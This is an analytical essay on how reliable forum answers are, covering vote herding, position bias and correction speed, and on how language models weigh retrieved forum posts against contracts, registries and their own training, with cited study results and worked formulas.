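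Someone willing to correct a mistake also has to see it soon. A mailing list delivers every message to every member, so a false statement reaches hundreds of people the same day. Visitors come to a Stack Overflow answer one at a time, usually because they have the same problem and want to fix it. This may be why members of the cancer list corrected seven of ten false statements within about nine hours, while 25 of the 32 certificate answers had no warning. Some insecure answers were sound advice when they were posted, so readers could not have caught the problem on the first day.

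Screening keeps out people who know nothing about the subject. Judging by r/AskDocs, it doesn't make the people who remain write complete answers.

Finally, forum answers should be correct more often when nobody gains from a wrong one. The graded studies barely cover money, but Stack Overflow rewards its users with reputation points, and even those have an effect. Chen's team found 109 users who had pasted the same security code under several questions. In a sample of 103 pairs of duplicated snippets, 46 did not directly answer the question. The team found nobody misleading people on purpose. One user with a high reputation had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without knowing they were insecure.

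The Norvale customer's question meets few of these conditions. She can't test the advice to "just give 30 days' notice" without cancelling, and by then she owes the fee. Few readers of a general subreddit are Norvale customers, the correction came a year late, and a rival provider's sales staff would gain if she left. Asking which department can waive the fee is safer, because many customers have made that call and she can check the answer by calling herself. The studies above graded code and health advice, so this assessment of consumer and legal questions is a prediction.

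### One person's experience and a general claim

Forums are full of personal testimony such as "This drug made me dizzy." Such a statement may be true, but the person who posts it can't know whether the drug caused the dizziness or how often it happens to others. Graders treat this testimony inconsistently. Under Esquivel's rules, a statement that began "I believe that" couldn't count as false. A forum full of honest but unrepresentative experiences could therefore receive an excellent grade and still mislead an assistant that generalized from the posts.

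The usual way to do this is to turn a count of posts into a rate. Take an invented drug with 10,000 users, of whom 500 (5%) get dizzy. Suppose one in ten of the dizzy users posts about the drug, and one in a hundred of the others. The forum then has 50 posts from people who got dizzy and 95 from people who didn't, so 34% of posters report dizziness. More generally, if a share $p$ of users have a side effect and are $r$ times as likely to post as the rest, the share of posters who report it is

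$$\frac{pr}{pr + 1 - p}$$

If 5% of a drug's users get dizzy ($p = 0.05$) and they are 10 times as likely to post as other users ($r = 10$), about a third of the people posting will report dizziness. An assistant that writes "about a third of users get dizzy" then overstates the rate almost sevenfold, even though every post it links to is true. It can't work back to the 5% because nobody knows $r$. Retrieval probably makes the problem worse, because a search for the drug's name and "dizziness" will tend to find threads that dizzy people started.

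Even if a thread correctly shows that 5% of people taking a drug feel dizzy, some of them would have felt dizzy anyway. If 4% of similar people would have felt dizzy over the same weeks without the drug, it accounts for only one percentage point. Estimating the drug's effect requires a comparison group, which a thread doesn't have.

Testimony can also make a risk look too small. In the chickenpox thread that Cole and colleagues studied, parents who saw little harm in exposing a baby relied largely on the experience of their own children, who had caught the disease at a similar age without problems. Suppose twenty parents had written that. If the true rate of complications were 14%, there would be a one in twenty chance that all twenty children had no complications. So even in a random sample, twenty good outcomes can't rule out a risk that most parents would refuse to take, and people who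 volunteer a story on Mumsnet aren't a random sample.

Forum testimony is good evidence that something can happen. If one honest customer reports that Norvale waived her cancellation fee, Norvale has waived a fee at least once, and it is worth asking for a waiver. But if an assistant writes that Norvale waives the fee for customers who ask, it is making a claim about the company's policy that nobody in the thread was in a position to make.

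## Do votes identify the correct answers?

Forums use votes to decide which answers readers see first. There is a good argument for trusting the result, because a majority of a large group can be right much more often than any one of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this in 1785 for a simple case, now known as the jury theorem, in which each voter independently chooses between two answers and picks the correct one with probability $p$. Adding voters makes a correct majority less likely if $p$ is below one half, but more likely if $p$ is above one half, and almost certain with enough voters.

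With 25 voters a majority needs at least 13 votes, so the probability that it is right is

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{25-k}$$

If 25 people vote independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time when each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right, but only about 15% of the time when that probability is 0.4. With 101 voters, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

Nobody reading a thread knows whether its voters are right more than half the time. They probably are for a question about a Python error, where readers can try the fix. But *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* raises the possibility that a wrong answer with intuitive appeal wins the most votes. The Norvale customer hopes to hear "just give 30 days' notice", and that advice is true of some other providers. If most people who vote on it have never read Norvale's contract,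 they may well be right less than half the time, and more votes would then make the thread less reliable.

### How copying shrinks a crowd

The theorem also requires voters to judge the answer independently. Suppose the 25 voters form five groups of five, and in each group the first person decides alone while the other four copy her. The forum still counts 25 votes, but only five people have judged the answer. At $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 68% of the time instead of 85%. If the other 24 voters all copy the first, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one person.

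Copying is usually partial. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two people's votes, then $n$ votes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example, each voter matches 4 of the other 24 perfectly and has no connection with the rest, so $\rho$ is 1/6 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 5. However many people vote, $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\rho$. With an average correlation of 0.1, ten thousand votes are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

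*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether people copy earlier votes. The five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, where users rate each other's comments. The researchers randomly altered the starting ratings of some comments. A comment that began with an extra upvote was 32% more likely to get an upvote from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Because the extra votes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality can't explain these increases.

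Downvotes worked differently, as Taylor (2013) explains in the *Science* paper on social influence bias. Some users added more downvotes while others corrected the rating, and the two responses cancelled out. Readers therefore tend to correct an unfair downvote but add to an unfair upvote, presumably including one that somebody bought.

The average comment in the experiment received only about three ratings, based on the total of 308,515 that UPI (2013) reported. One extra vote is a lot for such a comment but might matter much less for one with hundreds. According to MIT News, upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news, so the result may not carry over to programming questions. The experiment also didn't grade comments for truth, and herding helps a correct answer that gets a lucky early vote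 just as much as a wrong one.

### When people see each other's estimates

In a laboratory experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 Zurich students in groups of twelve and asked them questions with known answers, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for being close. Between estimates, some groups saw the average of everyone's estimates, some saw every estimate, and some saw nothing.

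The students who saw other people's estimates moved towards each other, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates. The researchers scored this from 0, when the truth lay outside all twelve estimates, to 6, when it lay between the two middle ones. Seeing other estimates lowered the score by about one point. These students nevertheless became more confident than those who saw no estimates.

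Some of that confidence was justified. For any set of estimates, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of the estimates. If the variance falls while the error of the mean stays the same, the individual estimates must have moved closer to the truth on average. But people outside the group are misled when they take twelve similar answers for twelve separate confirmations, and a person or an assistant reading a thread is in the same position.

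Later researchers disputed how general the result is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cited earlier work in which feedback from other participants had improved accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helps depends on the combination of how the first estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate the exchange. Even when copying doesn't make the group's answer worse, it makes a count of votes look like more evidence than it is.

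### Position and length

People can vote only for answers they have seen, and many don't read far down the page. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, accidentally tested the effect of position in August 2009, when it stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared votes before and after the change. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always put it first than when the order was random.

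They also paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the best answer to real questions about English usage. The workers saw either two or eight answers in random order, with invented scores that matched the order. They chose an answer from the top half of the list 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% of the time when there were eight. Once the researchers accounted for position, the invented scores made no significant difference.

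For questions with two answers, real votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites followed almost the same pattern as votes in the experiment, where chance decided which answer appeared first. This suggests that scores are a poor guide to quality. The real sites put the higher-scored answer first, and if that answer had usually been better, it should have received a larger share of the votes than the top answer in the experiment. With eight answers, the top answer did receive a larger share on the real sites, so quality may have had more influence there.

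Hiding scores may not help much if the order of comments stays the same. Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 68 matched software and data-science subreddits with visible or hidden scores, and found little to no evidence that hiding them reduced the attention early comments received. Moderators had chosen the setting, so the communities may have differed in other ways.

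Voters also seem to prefer answers that take up more of the page. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) analysed votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities to see which features of an answer predicted the next vote. The strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words there, and both grew more important as the number of answers rose. The absolute number of words had a slightly negative effect, so length seems to help only relative to the other answers. Links, ease of reading and the writer's reputation made little difference. These are correlations, and some long answers may deserve their votes because they are thorough.

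### When the wrong answer stays on top

A small preference for the top answer can stop the jury theorem from applying. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked 1,173 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two possible answers to questions such as how many dots were in a picture. Workers picked the top answer 52% of the time, and 59% of the time when it was labelled the most popular. The researchers had assigned that label at random.

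From these choices the researchers estimated what share of people take the top answer whatever its quality. Call this share $t$, and let $s$ be the probability that someone who does compare the answers picks the better one. People who click at random split evenly, so they can be left out. When the better answer is in second place, it gets a share $(1-t)s$ of the votes, and it can be sure of overtaking only if

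$$(1-t)\,s > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The estimated share of voters who pick the top answer regardless of its quality, $t$, was 5% without the label and 21% with it. At $t = 0.2$, the remaining voters must pick the better answer more than 62.5% of the time ($s > 0.625$) for it to win a majority of votes when it is second. Condorcet's voters, who are right 60% of the time, are below this threshold. With $s = 0.6$, the better answer gets 68% of votes when it is on top but only 48% when it is second, so whichever answer leads early tends to keep its lead. In simulations, the worse answer often still led after 20,000 votes, especially if it had started a few votes ahead, as earlier answers usually do.

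The workers had to choose exactly one of two answers, whereas a Reddit user can upvote several comments, downvote others or ignore them all, so the threshold of 0.625 doesn't apply directly to Reddit. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) describes the MusicLab experiment, which supports the general pattern. Visitors entered one of several parallel copies of a music site, each of which ranked the same songs by its own downloads. The best songs mostly ranked near the top and the worst near the bottom, but the rest could be popular in one copy and unpopular in another. Votes are probably better at burying terrible answers than at choosing between two plausible ones, which is the task readers need help with.

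### Good posts that nobody sees

Many posts don't get a fair vote. Gilbert (2013), as cited in the survey *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time they were submitted. According to Nieman Lab, his possible explanations include the time of day, the wording of the post and the submitter's knowledge of Reddit's communities.

Stoddard found a similar effect of luck on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. He selected articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Some appeared on the first page and others on the second, depending on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, and those that started on the second page finished with a median of 5.

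He is nonetheless the main defender of votes in this literature. He estimated how many votes each article would have received if the sites had hidden scores and shown every article to the same number of people. On both Reddit and Hacker News, actual popularity followed this estimate more closely than he had expected. Reposting helps because it gives a good link several chances to become popular.

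Two things limit what his result implies for answers. First, he measures quality by how people would vote under fair conditions, so a popular falsehood would count as high quality. Second, people seldom repost comments. The customer who reported a $180 bill in the Norvale thread a year later did so in a single reply, and if nobody read it that week, its score will probably stay at one.

Even answers that people see may have too few votes for the jury theorem to help much. The data on 250 Stack Exchange communities contain about 28 million votes on 8.6 million technical questions, or roughly three votes per question. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 65% of the time.

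### Scores compared with graded answers

The most direct check is to grade answers and then compare their scores, as Chen and colleagues did with 1,429 Java answers they had labelled as secure or insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Someone who always took the higher-scored answer might well have got less secure code than someone who ignored the scores.

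The insecure answers were also in threads with about twice as many views (36,508 on average, compared with 18,713), so more people had a chance to vote for them. That explains part of the gap in scores but probably not all of it. Dividing average score by average views gives about 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones. This adjustment is crude, and a few very popular answers could account for much of the remaining difference.

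Disabling the certificate check does get rid of the error, so votes for an answer that recommends it may be a fair measure of whether the code runs, which isn't what the researchers graded. For questions where the code only has to run, the correlation between votes and correctness could easily be positive, so the finding doesn't show that votes on Stack Overflow usually favor bad answers.

Little research compares the accuracy of health advice with high and low vote scores. Cornelisse and colleagues graded only the most upvoted physician reply to each question on r/AskDocs. Those replies received poor marks, but we can't tell from the study whether replies with lower scores were any better. This gap matters because assistants may carry the forum's ranking into their answers. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit's own assistant strongly favors comments that are already prominent.

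### Accepted answers and reputation

On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can also mark one answer as accepted. Of the 536 accepted answers that Chen and colleagues examined, 239 (45%) were insecure. The share was the same in their whole sample, so acceptance did not help identify secure answers.

Askers also seem to be less careful judges than other voters. In the study of 250 communities, Burghardt and colleagues found that an answer's position and share of the page predicted askers' choices even better than they predicted votes. Once an asker had accepted an answer, it became more likely to attract votes, although its text had not changed. Acceptance and a high score are therefore not independent evidence that an answer is correct. The researchers conclude that votes are probably a better standard of quality than acceptance.

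Reputation is meant to show which contributors are experts. A Stack Overflow user earns ten reputation points for each upvote on an answer, and the site calls people with at least 20,000 points trusted users. Someone could reach that level with 2,000 upvotes on answers about web page layout, then answer a question about encryption with the same reputation. The points also come from the votes whose reliability is in question, so a popular but insecure answer raises its writer's reputation.

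In Chen's sample, 26 of 72 answers by trusted users (36%) were insecure. That is below 45%, but a gap this size could easily arise by chance with only 72 answers. Across all the answers, writers of secure code had significantly higher reputations than writers of insecure code, but the difference was too small to help a reader. Points earned only on security questions would be a closer measure of expertise.

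### Correcting for position and popularity

A forum can correct for the effect of position if it records where each answer was ranked when each vote was cast. The dot-counting study proposed a ranking method that does this. Suppose there are two answers, and the one in second place gets 48 of 100 votes, so it loses by a plain count. If 20% of voters pick the top answer regardless, the other 80 people compared the two and gave the second answer 48 votes, or 60%, so the method ranks it first. In simulations, the method did at least as well as ranking by votes, and often better after 20 to 50 votes. An assistant that retrieves a thread usually gets only the final scores, so the forum would have to make the correction.

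The "surprisingly popular" method is meant to find an informed minority. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted. Suppose 35% of readers say that Norvale charges for leaving early and 65% say that it doesn't, but on average readers predicted that only 20% would say it charges. The method selects "it charges", because 35% is more than 20%. The reasoning is that customers who have paid the fee know that most people haven't heard of it, while those who haven't heard of it expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

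The method fails if the minority is mistaken and underestimated, and it needs predictions that forums don't collect. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how far people resist social influence to improve a group's estimate. This also needs data that forum scores lack, because they don't show what each voter thought before seeing everyone else's view.

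### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which already operates at scale on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a note becomes public only if enough people with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. A thousand favorable ratings from one political camp and none from the other will not make a note public, but far fewer from both can.

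Requiring two camps to agree before a note appears might help even if the members of each camp copy each other. Suppose they copy completely, so that each camp has in effect one vote, and each camp is right with probability 0.6, independently of the other. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the time. That is slightly better than a majority of five independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6. But the camps disagree 48% of the time, and then no note appears.

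The available check on accuracy is indirect. For *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) collected notes on politics and finance that raters had found helpful. They used GPT-5.5 to turn the notes and the posts they corrected into 15,992 separate claims, each labeled true or false according to the note. When the team checked claims independently, its judgments matched the labels in 90.3% of cases.

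Some of the remaining 9.7% did not come from errors in the notes. GPT-5.5 sometimes changed a claim's meaning, for example by sharpening or softening its wording, and other claims involved disputes such as the status of Kashmir. The team also didn't compare these notes with those a simple majority would have chosen, so the 90.3% can't be attributed to the rule about differing viewpoints. It also let the ratings settle for about three months, whereas an assistant reading a live thread has to use the ratings available that day.

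A forum could adopt the same rule, but it would work only where the two sides make different mistakes, as they often do on political claims. Programmers who disagree about politics have no reason to disagree about a certificate check, so both sides could approve an answer that turns the check off.

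## How do models weigh a forum post against other evidence?

Suppose the assistant retrieves both a claim from the 2023 thread that 30 days' notice is enough and Norvale's contract, which sets a fee. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and they use the same term when retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training. A language model has no built-in rule for settling such conflicts. It computes the probability of each possible next word from everything in its input, so which claim it repeats can depend on who made the claim, how often it appears and how it is worded.

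### A registry against a username

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on contradictory claims about people, buildings and companies. The subjects were all invented, so the models couldn't rely on facts from their training.

Each of the 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables identical except for one value. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, and the other as August 14, 1987. Each table had an invented source, which was a government office, newspaper, private person or social media user. The usernames imitated those Reddit suggests, such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between the two values.

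Many models favor a table because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers tried both orders. They measured a model's preference for a source as the change in an answer's probability when the sources are named:

$$\text{preference} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{sources named}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no sources})$$

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 50% when it sees no sources. If that rises to 62% when the 1986 date comes from a registry and the other date comes from a username, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points.

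All 13 models gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government offices first and newspapers second, with private people and social media users below them. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. That ranking would help the Norvale customer, since the contract is the best source for its own fees, but it would hurt her if Norvale's help page were out of date and only other customers had noticed.

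### Copies count for more than people

Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources over social media users. When two users each supplied a copy of the same table and a government office supplied one table that contradicted it, all 13 models preferred the users' answer. The average shift was 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice shifted the preference by 30 points, even though no second user had supplied it. When the table appeared once with both users listed above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's answer. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many people supplied it.

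Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Extra training for one small model worked better.

This matters for threads because commenters often repeat each other. If thirty people write "just give 30 days' notice" and the contract states the fee once, a model that behaves as these did may side with the commenters. Many of the thirty may only be repeating the first, just as people follow earlier votes when they vote. A high score may influence the model less than many replies making the same claim, because a comment with a score of 41 still appears only once.

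The experiment repeated tables word for word, but commenters paraphrase, so the effect could be smaller in real threads. Repetition also helps claims that are correct, and if a model is given only a snippet of a thread, the snippet may contain no repetition.

A similar pattern appears when retrieved text contradicts training. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on questions they could answer without retrieved text. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) Both models abandoned correct answers more often as the share of wrong passages rose. Their confidence was also inflated, even when only some of the passages were wrong.

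### Declining to answer

When two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source, a model has no basis for choosing between them. Schuster and colleagues included "Can't be answered" as a third option and measured how much probability the models assigned to it. With no sources named, eight of the 13 models assigned it less than 10% on average. Only Qwen2.5-32B exceeded 50%, at 59%, and its figure fell to 46% when the researchers named the sources. For most models, naming the sources changed this probability little.

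These results come from a deliberately simplified test. The models had to pick an option without reasoning step by step, and they couldn't describe both claims, as an assistant writing prose can. The test included no commercial assistants. The tables also lacked the tone, replies and surrounding discussion that might change how a model treats a real comment.

### Retrieved text against training

Forum posts also contradict answers that models would get right on their own. An early study of such conflicts, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and birthplaces, giving them reference texts in which the answers had been altered. GPT-4o adopted the false answer on 61% of the questions it had answered correctly without the text, and Claude Opus on 31%. The other four models ranged from 40% to 63%.

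Models were less likely to adopt an answer far from their own, or to give up an answer they had been confident in. For example, GPT-4o accepted Sevastopol as one man's birthplace but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". This offers little protection against the Norvale thread, because 30 days' notice is a believable contract term.

Searching helps a model only if it uses the text it retrieves. When the text was right and their own answer was wrong, the six models adopted the text's answer 79% to 90% of the time.

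How often models follow false text depends heavily on how researchers write it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. One study swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. The other used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested newer models on 3,629 questions about news events, using mostly fluent false passages. The ordinary prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. A second prompt told the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy, then either answer from it or decline. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

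| Model | Older events, ordinary prompt (%) | Older events, checking prompt (%) | Recent events, ordinary prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6 |

The older events happened before the models' training data ended, and the recent ones happened after. These rates aren't directly comparable with ClashEval's, which count only questions the model had answered correctly on its own.

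Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about recent events. It is reasonable for a model to adopt the only evidence it has, but its answer then depends on whoever wrote the passage. A model that retrieves live forum content is often in the same position, for example when users are discussing last week's price change.

The checking prompt backfired on older events because it also told the model to rely on the passage. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions in a test on 902 recent questions. Telling models to prioritize the passage, without asking them to check it, raised adoption in all five models they compared. Adoption was somewhat lower with the checking prompt than with the priority instruction alone. A developer who tells an assistant to base its answers on search results may therefore make it more likely to repeat a forum's mistakes.

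*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model could answer. When given a plausible text supporting a wrong answer, the models usually chose that answer, though GPT and Claude did so least often. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. The models chose wrong answers far less often on an older set of questions whose false texts were blatantly wrong.

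### Does casual wording make a claim less convincing?

Forum posts are usually informal and rarely cite references, so models might be less likely to accept their claims. A *Lancet Digital Health* study by Omar and colleagues partly supports this. It tested 20 models on false medical claims in hospital discharge notes, invented cases and social media posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted mistakes in discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, but almost 47% of those in discharge summaries.

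The notes and posts were different texts, so style alone may not explain the gap. As Luo and colleagues point out, the study also didn't check beforehand that the models could give the correct answers.

Luo's team compared formats more closely by writing the same false claim as a casual post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal document such as a scientific paper. They then asked the models to use the text in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. The format mainly affected Claude Sonnet 5, which refused more often when the text was more formal and detailed. The other models mostly did the task whatever the format, so casual wording alone gave little protection. However, GPT-5.4 often corrected the claim while doing the task.

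### Relevance as a substitute for quality

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined which features of a text make a model more likely to agree with it. They collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and counted how often its answer agreed with each.

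The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone made no difference or made the paragraphs less convincing. But a paragraph won substantially more often when they added an opening line saying that the text was about the question.

Forum threads may have this advantage without any editing, because the title is often the user's question. "How do I cancel this internet contract?" matches what the Norvale customer asks more closely than a page headed "Schedule of charges" does. A reply that says only "not true anymore" barely resembles the question, so the model may give it little weight even when it has retrieved the whole thread.

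Wan's team used models from 2023 or earlier, told them to rely only on the text provided, and left out web addresses and dates. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. The format test by Luo and colleagues comes closest, but it measured how models handle a false text, not which of two texts they favor. In that test, nearly all responses flagged a conflict for the least plausible texts, but only about 25% did for the most plausible.

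### Site names, dates and scores

Retrieved threads usually come with a web address, and the site name can influence a model even when the content is unchanged. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied how 12 models chose products, hotels and academic papers from live search results. They swapped the site names on pairs of items that met the same requirements. Models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the name of a site they favored. The effect was mostly smaller for hotels and papers.

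Models also relied more on the site name when information was missing. When neither product listing gave a price, adding the same price to both weakened the preference based on site name in all five models tested. A snippet from a thread leaves out a lot, such as which contract the commenter had, so a model may rely on what it associates with Reddit instead. Song's team didn't test factual claims, so their results don't show whether doing so would make an answer more or less accurate.

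Follower counts are the closest thing to a forum score that researchers have varied directly. All 13 models Schuster tested favored a social media user with at least a thousand followers over one with fewer than a hundred. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that when 12 models judged news sources by follower count, some favored sources with more followers and others favored those with fewer. The two studies used different models and different tasks, with Khan's team asking about journalistic standards rather than a disputed fact.

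Dates can also influence which text a model favors. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that models comparing two responses consistently favored one labeled 2025 over one labeled 1950. A similar preference could help when a recent forum reply corrects an old comment, if the model can see the dates.

A model's stated preferences among sources don't reliably predict its choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model's stated preference was significantly opposed to its behavior. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini directly, it seemed to favor sources with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to sources with more followers when it chose between news stories.

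Goyal and colleagues studied real Reddit threads and their scores. Reddit's own assistant tended to select prominent comments, even when the researchers compared only top-level comments. However, they did not vary the scores, so the model may not have been responding to them. The search step may have supplied prominent comments more often. A direct test would give a model the same comment with a score of 4 in some runs and 400 in others, but none of these studies did that.

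## Does adding forum content make answers more accurate?

Forum threads can correct a model's wrong answers or introduce errors into right ones, so their effect on accuracy depends on how often the model would be right without them and on how good the threads are. Two experiments compared the same models with and without Reddit posts. The posts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on exam questions and lowered it on political claims. Neither experiment tested a consumer assistant on live threads, so the effect on everyday answers is still unknown.

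### Gains and losses

Let $a$ be the model's closed-book accuracy. When the model is wrong, the forum is right with probability $g$, and the model then adopts the forum's answer with probability $u$. When the model is right, the forum is wrong with probability $b$, and the model then adopts the wrong answer with probability $v$. Adding forum content changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,g\,u - a\,b\,v$$

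Suppose $g = 0.6$, $u = 0.8$, $b = 0.2$ and $v = 0.5$. A model that is right 70% of the time on its own gains 0.30 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14.4 percentage points and loses 0.70 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7.0, so its accuracy rises by 7.4 points. A model that is right 95% of the time on its own gains 2.4 points and loses 9.5, so its accuracy falls by 7.1. Adding forum content raises accuracy only if the model's accuracy on its own is below $a = gu/(gu + bv)$, which is about 83% here.

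The adoption rates in this example are in the range that *ClashEval* measured, but the values of $g$ and $b$ are invented. The forum's overall accuracy is a poor estimate of $g$. Models are trained on forum posts, so they may share a forum's popular mistakes, and the questions they get wrong are often hard for forum users too. Because their errors overlap in these ways, $b$ is probably lower than the forum's overall error rate.

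The relevant $a$ is the accuracy on questions for which the assistant searches. Few models will have learned a small broadband company's cancellation fee in training, so reading a thread can do little to reduce the accuracy of the Norvale customer's assistant. It could reduce accuracy more on a textbook question about drug interactions, which a model is more likely to answer correctly without searching.

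### Web search in general

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured the effect of web search as a whole, where most pages aren't forum threads. It tested four models on 783 questions about facts settled before their training ended, such as who ran a company in a given year. Each model answered once with search off and once with search available, and stated its confidence both times.

| Model | Accuracy without search (%) | Accuracy with search (%) | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
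|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The two weaker models gained more than 30 points and the two stronger ones about 15, which is consistent with the formula. Claude Haiku chose to search for 681 of the questions. Without search, it had answered 243 of those correctly (36%) and 438 incorrectly. With search, 295 of the wrong answers became right, so $gu$ was 295/438, or 0.67, and 33 of the right answers became wrong, so $bv$ was 33/243, or 0.14.

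Haiku got 79% of the other 102 questions right without searching, so it mostly searched on questions where its accuracy had more room to improve.

Those rates don't carry over to other models. If they had applied to GPT-5 on every question, search would have added about 6 points to its accuracy, but it added 15. A stronger model may write better search queries or be less likely to abandon a right answer because of what it retrieves.

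Search made the stated confidence of all four models less reliable. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but that may not fully explain the reported errors. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, so even if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been 0.093, well below the reported 0.17. Either some answers were underconfident or the calculation covered only some of the questions.

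Accuracy also depends heavily on which pages a search returns. On 288 further questions whose answers had changed since training, the models got 61 to 71% right with their built-in search, and 85 to 91% right when they received a summary of the top two Google results instead. Two annotators examined a sample of the built-in search's failures on these questions and attributed 40 to 53% of them to outdated, weak or insufficient sources. They didn't record how many of those sources were forums.

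### Exam questions

The experiment that comes closest to isolating forum content used a fixed archive. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on five sets of exam questions. They collected 380 billion words of text from different kinds of source, cut it into 256-word passages, and gave the model the three passages that best matched each question. They then repeated the test with one kind of source at a time, keeping the questions and the model the same.

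| Text the model could retrieve | Average accuracy (%) | Science and maths questions in MMLU (%) | MMLU Pro (%) | Competition maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 46.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 48.9 | 63.0 | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| Reddit | 49.0 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 45.9 |
| Wikipedia (2023 copy) | 49.4 | 61.6 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| Educational text | 51.3 | 62.2 | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| Maths pages | 51.6 | 63.5 | 44.1 | 52.7 |
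| All sources | 52.2 | 64.6 | 47.7 | 50.3 |

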